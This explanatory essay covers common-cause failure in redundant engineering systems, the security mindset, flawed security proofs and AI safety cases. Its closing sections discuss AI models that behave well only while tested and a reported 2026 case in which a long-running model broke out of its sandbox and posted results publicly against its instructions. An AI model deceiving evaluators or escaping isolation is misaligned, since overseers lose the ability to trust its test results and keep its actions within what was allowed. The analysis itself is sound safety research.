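Suppose a plant has several identical cooling pumps, any one of which is enough. The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. It divides each pump's failures into those that affect only that pump and a share, β, that affect every pump in the group. The main assumption, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide to reliability software, is that a common cause disables all the components at once. If each pump fails with probability q when needed, the probability that all n pumps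 fail is

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures that hit every pump | Two pumps both fail | Three pumps all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

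When β is 10%, a second pump makes a loss of cooling about ten times less likely, but a third cuts the remaining risk by less than 1%. Adding more identical pumps can't bring the probability of losing cooling below βq. Once the plant has two pumps, halving the shared failures reduces the risk far more than installing ten more pumps.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. If staff start both pumps together 1,000 times, there is a 90% chance that they will never see both fail at once.

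### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

A second computer running the same program gives no protection against programming errors, because both computers will get the same inputs wrong. The alternative is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own program and the system takes a majority vote among the results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never speak to each other.

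Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Imagine a large pool of programmers who could each have written the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If engineers pick two programs from the pool at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

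The first term is what independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two programs receive the same inputs, 1% of which are hard. Each program fails on a hard input one time in ten and never fails on the rest. Each therefore fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in 1,000,000. But both fail on 1 in 100 of the hard inputs, so the actual rate of joint failure is 1 in 10,000. Once one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too.

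Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they calculated with distributions they considered plausible. In their main example, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Bringing the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ by majority vote would take five programs if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when difficulty varies. Even with varying difficulty, a majority vote of five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program.

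Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get some input wrong, a single program fails on it 60% of the time, but a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and each further pair of programs raises the failure rate.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that engineers might pick. A particular pair could do better than independence predicts if the two programs never fail on the same input, but engineers can't count on having picked such a pair.

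### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and John Knight tested the assumption of independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

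Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two cases.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared ones turned up at both universities. The student with the most experience of such systems,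 who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others. The programs may have shared so many faults because compilers and tests catch most random slips, leaving mainly misunderstandings that many people share.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions did not fail independently for this problem. They advised engineers not to use N-version programming where lives depend on it until there was more evidence.

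Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected strongly, calling the experiment a classroom exercise with casual programming and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment, programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair was identical.

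Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their critics should have counted failures rather than faults, because voting protects against failures and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign in UCLA's papers that anyone there had tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so the six programs had little room to differ.

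Their best evidence came from a later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the research team. The failures were again not independent, which largely answers the objection that the 1986 result came from sloppy methods. The objection about scale is stronger, because all of these programs were small and nearly all the programmers were students.

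### What different versions still gain

The same experiments show that diversity helps:

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three with a majority vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 17 times |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |

If the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about one input in a million. They failed about 40 times as often, though still much less often than a single program.

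The essay *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that the gain from using three programs is too small to justify the cost when engineers could protect the system in other ways. Testing complicates the calculation, because finding and removing faults makes each program more reliable but can leave the programs less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off.

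Shared faults may be less common in some mature products. In *Independence in N-Version Programming*, a researcher who tests compilers (programs that translate code for a computer to run) writes that he half expected to find several with the same mistake, copied from a standard textbook, but had found none. However, comparing compilers with one another would not reveal a mistake that all of them share. Programs written by language models seem to share mistakes, as people's programs do. According to *Reliability via n version programming* (2026), their programs failed much less often than the students' programs of 1986, but still contained similar mistakes and failed together.

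Diversity is most useful where a system can respond safely to a disagreement. Swedish railway engineers used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. Trains were in danger only if both programs made the same mistake at the same time. An aircraft's flight controls usually have no equivalent of a red signal, so engineers need a majority of the programs to be right.

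### Three accidents

Shared misunderstandings caused the joint failures in these experiments. In physical systems, backups often fail together because they are in the same place.

In 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. One held a candle near the seal to look for draughts, and the flame set the foam in it alight. The fire spread along the cables into the first reactor's building. Cables for several safety systems ran close together there, so the fire disabled all of that reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The operators lowered the pressure and kept the core covered with water using other pumps not intended for emergencies, and the fuel was not damaged. Analysts who gave each pump its own failure rate in a fault tree would have missed this danger unless they had also traced the cables. American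 regulators later required plants to separate the cables of redundant systems or protect them from fire.

**United Airlines 232, 1989.** The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own pumps and fluid. The pumps drew on power sources of different designs. The aviation industry considered the loss of all three systems impossible and did not train pilots for it. It reasoned that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that such a loss would not occur, which is the same test that the FAA lets manufacturers use to rule out a failure. But all three systems had pipes in the tail, close to one of the engines. On 19 July 1989, a crack caused a large rotating disc in that engine to burst in flight. Fragments cut the pipes of two systems, and the break-up of the engine disabled the third. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining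 engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft crashed on landing, killing more than 100 of the 296 people on board.

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. The rocket carried two units that measured its position and movement, one active and one backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the two units as identical in hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4 and included a calculation that had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and one value in that calculation became too large for the space the program allowed for it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight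 data. The computer turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

Programmers had identified seven values that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these could not become too large or had a wide safety margin. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path.

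The software shut each unit down on any error because the designers had thought only about random hardware faults. Switching off a broken unit and using the backup is sensible after a hardware fault, but the programming error led the software to switch off two units that still worked. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimate instead.

The three accidents called for different kinds of separation. Distance or a fire barrier would have helped at Browns Ferry. Differently routed pipes would have helped the DC-10, whose varied power sources made no difference once the fluid had leaked out. Distance would not have helped Ariane 5, because both units had the same error. A separately written program might have saved it, but the specification for the units left out the Ariane 5 flight path, so a second team working from that specification could easily have made the same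 mistake.

### When extra protection changes behaviour

Unlike pumps, people know when they have a backup. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear plants needed more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make a plant less secure:

- An additional guard may be working for the attackers. Sagan calls this a common-mode error, because one insider can defeat the whole force.
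- Guards may pay less attention because they expect someone else to notice an intruder. He calls this social shirking.
- Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation.

In the formula for a new layer, F × q + c, F is how often accidents start, q is the share that the layer fails to stop, and c is the accidents that the layer causes. An insider among the guards increases c, shirking increases q, and overcompensation increases F. An engineer who assumes that adding the layer leaves F unchanged will overstate the benefit.

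How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard stops 75% of attacks and each additional guard makes every member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn compared this with a version in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and another in which the reduction is 5%. If any one guard can stop the attack, the chance of stopping it is roughly as follows:

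| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless. Bunn finds that implausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think those forces are useless.

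Bunn also gives reasons why more guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. A plant with more guards can also require two to be present for critical tasks, so one insider has less power. But he also warns of other dangers of hiring in a hurry, such as tired guards and weaker background checks, and cites interviews suggesting that both happened at some plants after 2001.

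Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation built on those hypotheses can show what follows from them, but not how real guards behave. Bunn suggests a better source of evidence, the exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. Researchers could use them to compare guard forces of different sizes, although guards who know about an exercise are unlikely to shirk.

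Sagan's argument is a convincing warning against treating guards, inspectors or reviewers as independent components. It is not a good reason to have fewer of them without evidence about how they behave, and Sagan did not recommend that.

### How engineers look for shared causes

Nuclear analysts search the fault tree for groups of components that share a design, manufacturer, installation crew, maintenance procedure or room. For each group, they add an event to the tree in which several of the components fail together, and they estimate its probability from records of past failures.

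The beta-factor model is often too crude for a system with three pumps, because a real cause may disable only two of them. The handbook of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also covers the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, in which analysts estimate separately how often a failure involves two components, three components and so on. If some common causes would leave the third pump working, these models estimate a larger benefit from having it than the beta-factor model does.

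Finding a fault in one component should make analysts more worried about similar ones. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and 10% of failures are shared, finding that one has failed raises the chance that the other has failed too from 0.1% to about 10%. The NRC applies this reasoning when it judges how serious a problem at a plant is. If a deficiency affects one component, analysts also raise the assumed chance that all the similar ones fail together, and this increase often accounts for much of the estimated risk. Analysts can overestimate the risk if they group components that have little in common.

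Software engineers have no comparable store of failure records, and Knight and Leveson suggested that they needed their own techniques for finding shared failures and designing them out. One attempt is fault injection. In *Reducing Uncertainty About Common-Mode Failures*, Voas, Ghosh and colleagues apply it to separately written programs, deliberately disturbing them to check whether they fail in the same way.

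Even when engineers find no shared cause, good practice is to assume some dependence. American nuclear analysts can start from a general estimate based on failures across the industry and adjust it for the type of component. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers score a design on factors such as separation, diversity and maintenance. For a pair of channels, they then convert the score into β, the share of one channel's failures that also disable the other. Even the best score gives a β of about 0.5% for the control electronics and 1% for sensors and valves, and the worst gives 5% and 10%. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, a β of 0.5% makes a joint failure about six times as likely as it would be if the channels were independent.

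These default values mostly apply to similar components, such as two pumps of the same make. They account much less well for a single cause that disables different kinds of systems, as the cable fire did at Browns Ferry. To find such a cause, someone has to trace the cables and pipes through the actual building and work out what a fire or flood in each room would destroy.

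## The security mindset and the limits of proofs

Failure rates describe accidental fires much better than they describe sabotage, because a saboteur can study the plans and pick the room where the cables of every safety system run together. People who protect computers, money and buildings against deliberate attack therefore judge safety differently, using a way of thinking they call the security mindset.

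### Two meanings of the term

In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card the buyer could send in with an address to get some by mail. The friend was surprised that ants could be mailed. Schneier, a security technologist, was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail.

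Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time, and they do, using tools such as fault trees. One commenter drew a better distinction between engineers, who mostly study failures nobody intends, such as floods and lightning strikes, and security professionals, who study failures an intelligent person has arranged. The commenter added that unintended failures are often far more likely, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. Schneier also doubts that the mindset is easy to teach. Colin Percival disagrees in *Security is Mathematics*, arguing that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions.

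Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the term "security mindset" a narrower meaning in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. He distinguishes it from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. For him, security mindset is the rarer skill of doubting one's own reasoning and looking for a design whose safety rests on a short argument with few assumptions.

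His example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could encrypt that key too and hide a second one, and continue until he had seven keys in seven places. A better designer stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The computer can still check what a user types, but a thief who reads the whole disk does not get the passwords.

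The seven keys have the same weakness as identical backup pumps, because a single bug that exposes the entire disk would give an attacker all of them. Yudkowsky would still protect the disk, in case the hash has a secret flaw, but he wants one main defence that should hold by itself. An amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in a row has no such defence, and a professional may break all twenty in an afternoon. Yudkowsky also concedes that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so the shortest argument is not always the best.

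### Failure by chance and failure by search

A system's failure rate is an average over the situations it meets. If p(x) is how often input x occurs in normal use, and F(x) is 1 when the system fails on x and 0 when it doesn't, then

failure rate = sum of p(x) × F(x) over all inputs.

An attacker looks for an x with F(x) = 1 and uses it every time, rather than drawing inputs from p. If one input in a billion triggers a fault, normal users will meet it about once in a billion uses, but someone who knows that input can make any copy of the system fail whenever he likes, because all the copies contain the same fault. Three billion random tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in normal use is below one in a billion, but they would give hardly any protection against an attacker.

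MIRI's dialogue gives a more extreme example, a program that reads one kilobyte at a time and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one.

Yudkowsky thinks an attacker's hostility matters less than the search for unusual outcomes. Anything that selects strongly for such outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even without hostile intent. His case for applying the security mindset to AI depends on this claim.

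### Habits that follow

**Stating assumptions as checkable claims.** Yudkowsky suggests writing down why one believes a system is safe, without words such as "secure" or "too hard". "Nobody can guess the password" only states the desired result. He replaces it with several claims that someone could check: every password has at least 50 bits of randomness, the system accepts one attempt per second on each connection, no attacker continues for more than a month, and none opens more than 300,000 connections at once. Within these limits, an attacker could make about 800 billion guesses. If the system picks each password at random from 2⁵⁰ possibilities (about 10¹⁵), the chance that one of those guesses is correct is below 1 in 1,000.

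This probability holds against an intelligent attacker because the defender supplied the randomness. It stops holding if users choose their own passwords, which is easy to notice from the list. Making the same kind of list would have helped at Fukushima. The claim that the site was protected against tsunamis rested on the assumption that no earthquake in the stretch of trench opposite the plant would cause one. Few people would have been confident of that once they saw it written down.

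**Treating odd behaviour as evidence.** *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, discusses companies that sent email from invented addresses at donotreply.com. They assumed that replies would go nowhere, but someone registered the domain and began to receive them, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but any company could have avoided it by not using an address it didn't control.

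The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody can see how to exploit it. A crash means some part of the program does not work as its authors believed, so they no longer know what else it might do. Feynman reasoned the same way about the Shuttle's scorched O-rings.

Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, describes the custom in computer security of gathering around a new idea and trying to break it. Designers are bad at breaking their own work because they know how they meant it to function. One reader proposed offering money to anyone who could break a test version of a product, so that people would actually search for flaws. Another replied that companies often refuse to pay for bugs that the person in charge doesn't consider important.

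Engineers call everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold the trusted computing base. They try to keep it small so that it is easier to check, but this limits what the system can do. A character in the dialogue estimates that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular operating system, can do, because its developers cannot review that much code. She also expects a new and complex system to take at least 50% or two years longer to build securely, whichever is less, and insists that nobody can add robustness at the end.

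These are a fictional character's estimates, and Yudkowsky offers little evidence for his strongest claim, that people without the mindset always fail to secure a complex system. One reader who had worked in fraud prevention pointed out that banks accept some theft each year because stopping all of it would cost more. This makes sense when losses are small and a bank can repay them. The dialogue itself accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is often right for software that cannot hurt anyone. The stricter standard is appropriate for systems where one successful attack would be intolerable.

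### Three protocols that experts trusted

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker would search for. Formal verification is a proof, usually checked by machine, that a model of a system meets a written specification. The guarantee can still fail if the proof contains a mistake, the specification leaves out something people need, or the model differs from the real system. All three problems have occurred in cryptography.

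In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages, that two computers could use to confirm each other's identity. They warned that such protocols were prone to subtle errors that normal operation was unlikely to reveal. In 1989 Needham and two colleagues analysed the protocol with a formal logic and missed a flaw. Gavin Lowe found in 1995 that a dishonest participant could impersonate someone else, and he fixed the protocol by adding a name to one message. Needham and his colleagues had missed the flaw because they had assumed in their logic that the participants were honest.

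The handshake in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, failed for a different reason. A device and a network use the handshake to agree on a secret key. Researchers at Stanford published a proof in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker could still undermine the encryption. Their attack was consistent with the theorem, which covered agreeing on a key but not how a device starts to use it afterwards. The specification was too narrow for what Wi-Fi users needed. The proof may have delayed the discovery, if it persuaded researchers that there was nothing left to find.

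In the third case, the proof itself was flawed. OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced in 1994, mixes a message with random data before encryption. Combined with the RSA encryption system, it became an industry standard, partly because people believed it had a security proof. It was meant to prevent an attacker from learning anything about a message, even if he could have other messages of his choice decrypted. Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP had a technical property and claimed, without proving it, that this property was enough.

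Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* showed that the published security proof for the encryption scheme OAEP had a gap. The proof covered only attackers who stop requesting decryptions before they see the encrypted message they want to read. Shoup also showed that no proof of the standard kind could close the gap for OAEP in general.

Shoup stressed that this was not an attack on OAEP with RSA. That combination turned out to be secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", because RSA has special algebraic properties. Shoup sketched a proof for one version of RSA, and *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) then proved it for RSA in general. Shoup commented that the general proof gives a less meaningful guarantee at typical key sizes than his own proof for a modified scheme. These proofs also treat a practical scrambling function as perfectly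 random, which it isn't, so they don't strictly establish that the real system is secure.

For about six years, then, an industry relied on a true conclusion with an invalid justification. Similarly, the faults in the collider bounds did not make the colliders dangerous. But OAEP's users were lucky that somebody had paired it with RSA.

### Programs with machine-checked proofs

People checked the original OAEP argument by reading it. Proof assistants are programs that can check every step mechanically, which makes a slip like Bellare and Rogaway's very unlikely. In Ord and colleagues' terms, mechanical checking makes it almost certain that the calculation is correct, but does much less to ensure that the model is adequate.

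Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the mistakes that remain. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a server crashes. Each system had a machine-checked proof. By reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs:

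| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that a server would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Unproved code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | The code assumed that a whole request would arrive in one piece |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

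Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithms, for example, needed a network that never loses or duplicates a message, but the servers communicated by a method that can do both. Some of the bugs crashed servers or made them return wrong data, even though the theorem was still true.

Just as important, the researchers found no errors in the protocols (last row), although they spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for them. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the researchers found many such errors among the known bugs of mature systems without proofs. The proofs had also confined the remaining bugs to small parts of the code, usually a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. A testing kit that the researchers built for those parts could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

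Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to estimate a general bug rate. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere, such as in the tools.

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a computer, provide a larger test. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers. They found more than 325 previously unreported bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code for some program. CompCert's core has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Its errors were in parts without a proof and in an incomplete description of one type of processor. After its developers fixed these, tests using about six years of computer time found no more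 wrong code. The team found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, though it had found them in those of every other compiler.

These studies are better evidence than the three protocols because the Utah team and Fonseca's group chose their systems before they knew what they would find, whereas stories about failed proofs spread for the same reason as stories about failed forecasts. Both groups found that proofs work very well for what they cover, and that the remaining faults are mostly at the edges of that coverage. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has good reason to spend most of the remaining effort on the specification and the connecting code. The same applies to proposals to prove AI systems safe, and to proofs that AI systems write.

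### Does the mindset apply to AI?

Yudkowsky wrote his dialogues with AI in mind. He believes any complex system under strong optimisation pressure, whether from outside or inside, needs as much care as a secure operating system. In one example, a developer wants to monitor how quickly an AI system improves itself overnight, and someone replies that sudden improvement is unlikely. Yudkowsky answers that the developer shouldn't have to guess. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more. It would then be safe however quickly it improved, provided the suspension mechanism works. For the same reason, he prefers a list of permitted methods to a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can list every harmful method in advance.

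Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and that machine learning produces such strange results that intuitions from any other field are likely to mislead. His main point is that training has no adversary. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. But if a training method gives an AI system good values 99% of the time, the training process will not adapt to defeat it. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

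He is right that the 99% would not decay in the same way. Whether 99% is enough depends on how many systems developers train and how much harm one failure could do. If they used the method for 100 systems and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one turned out badly. Developers could reduce this risk with ordinary reliability methods if they could tell which system had failed.

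Defenders of the security mindset reply that it applies even without an adversary. Training is a search for behaviour that scores well, and a capable optimiser can find gaps in the scoring much as an attacker finds gaps in a program. Suppose that, out of a million possible behaviours, the scoring mistakenly ranks a harmful one highest. A system behaving at random would hardly ever show it, but training that tries many behaviours and strengthens the best-scoring ones might settle on it. The developer's average error rate over ordinary behaviour would then be as misleading as the software tester's.

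Critics answer that training exploits scoring mistakes less readily than the argument implies, because large models already trained on a great deal of text tend to interpret limited instructions roughly as people meant them. Both sides need experiments, rather than analogies, to settle how often it happens.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Pope accepts that users attack AI systems after release. In 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever user. He also accepts that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would itself be an adversary. But he thinks developers should aim to avoid creating such a system, and that an AI's values need not be so robust that no input could corrupt them. He argues that no human meets that standard, since extreme pain or exhaustion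 could make anyone act badly. He thinks it matters instead whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid such situations. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating hostile systems, but considers it much harder than Pope does.

The remaining disagreement is about how likely training is to produce a hostile system that its developers don't recognise. If this is very unlikely, testers can mostly treat a new model as a machine that might be faulty. Otherwise, they have to consider that the model may behave well only because it is being tested, in which case its average test result would be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

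Pope also objects to the pessimism that he thinks goes with the mindset. In the interview Pope was answering, Yudkowsky said that he must be wrong about something, but compared this to a mistake in building a first rocket, which is unlikely to make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replies that Yudkowsky is a commentator on the rocket, not its builder, and that if some of his reasons for expecting it to fail are wrong, its chances improve. This is a good reply, because a long argument for disaster can contain mistakes just as a long argument for safety can, and finding one should move people back towards what they would have believed without it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they say relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have an interest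 in the answer because they were defending their own work on AI, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

The mindset is therefore more useful for checking a claim that an AI system is safe than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If a reviewer finds a gap in a developer's safety argument, the developer has lost its reason for calling the system safe, and needs to repair the argument or find another before relying on it. The gap does not show that the system is dangerous, just as Shoup did not show that OAEP with RSA was insecure.

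## Safety arguments for AI systems

In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases like those of aviation and nuclear power an "aspirational north star", but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

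### What a safety case for AI has to show

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the usual definition of a safety case to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI wants the argument made earlier, because a model that can run code and use tools can do damage during training.

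The simplest safety argument is that the model isn't capable of serious harm. Once that stops being true, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop the model or its users from causing harm, or that the model would not attempt it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds at which the argument has to change. At "High", the company may not deploy a model until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", it needs adequate safeguards during development too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

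An internal group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is very hard to verify, but investigators can at least compare it with later accidents, which they can't do with the word "sufficiently".

### Four questions from older industries

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked for decades on the assurance of critical software, ask AI developers four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how the stakes should change the way people build it, and how much people should trust it.

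The developer of a frontier model can't fully list its hazards, because they arise in products that other companies build with the model and that the developer may never see. Much of the hazard analysis therefore falls to the people who build those products. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers work through some representative applications in detail. They also want the system boundary drawn widely enough to include the machinery that distributes updates and the users, who will find uses nobody planned.

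How good a system must be depends partly on what people will tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. They criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 for concentrating on catastrophes started by malicious users. Ordinary errors can also matter when a model has enough users. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that gives a billion answers a day would give a thousand harmful ones a day.

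Their answer to the third question is the most awkward for AI. To reach very high reliability, engineers use different methods from those they use for everyday software, and these methods depend on understanding how the design works in every circumstance. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody yet understands such a network in that way. Developers therefore have to treat it as a closed box, for example by running random tests or trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence", which fits the limits on what testing alone can prove.

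A safety argument for an AI system needs a theory connecting what a test measured to what the developer wants to conclude. For example, a developer may have found that a model deceived nobody in 10,000 tests, but the useful claim is that it does not deceive users. The argument also depends on how well the same evidence would fit the opposite conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and an honest model would pass the tests 98% of the time. If a deceptive model would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 2%. If a deceptive model can recognise the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.7%, and the number of tests hardly matters.

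Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and should set levels of recognition at which a run may not proceed (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

### Isolation that did not hold

Developers often train and test models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the programs running in it. In 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) reached real systems from environments that several developers had believed were isolated. OpenAI has identified some of the assumptions that failed.

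OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. After about an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox and posted a result on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to report only on an internal channel. Tests before its internal release had not revealed this tendency.

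The sandbox had looked strong partly because earlier models gave up. If each attempt to escape independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a model that tries once will almost always fail, but one that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of escaping the same sandbox. The sandbox's good record had depended on both the sandbox and the old models, just as the Therac-20's record had depended on both its software and its interlocks.

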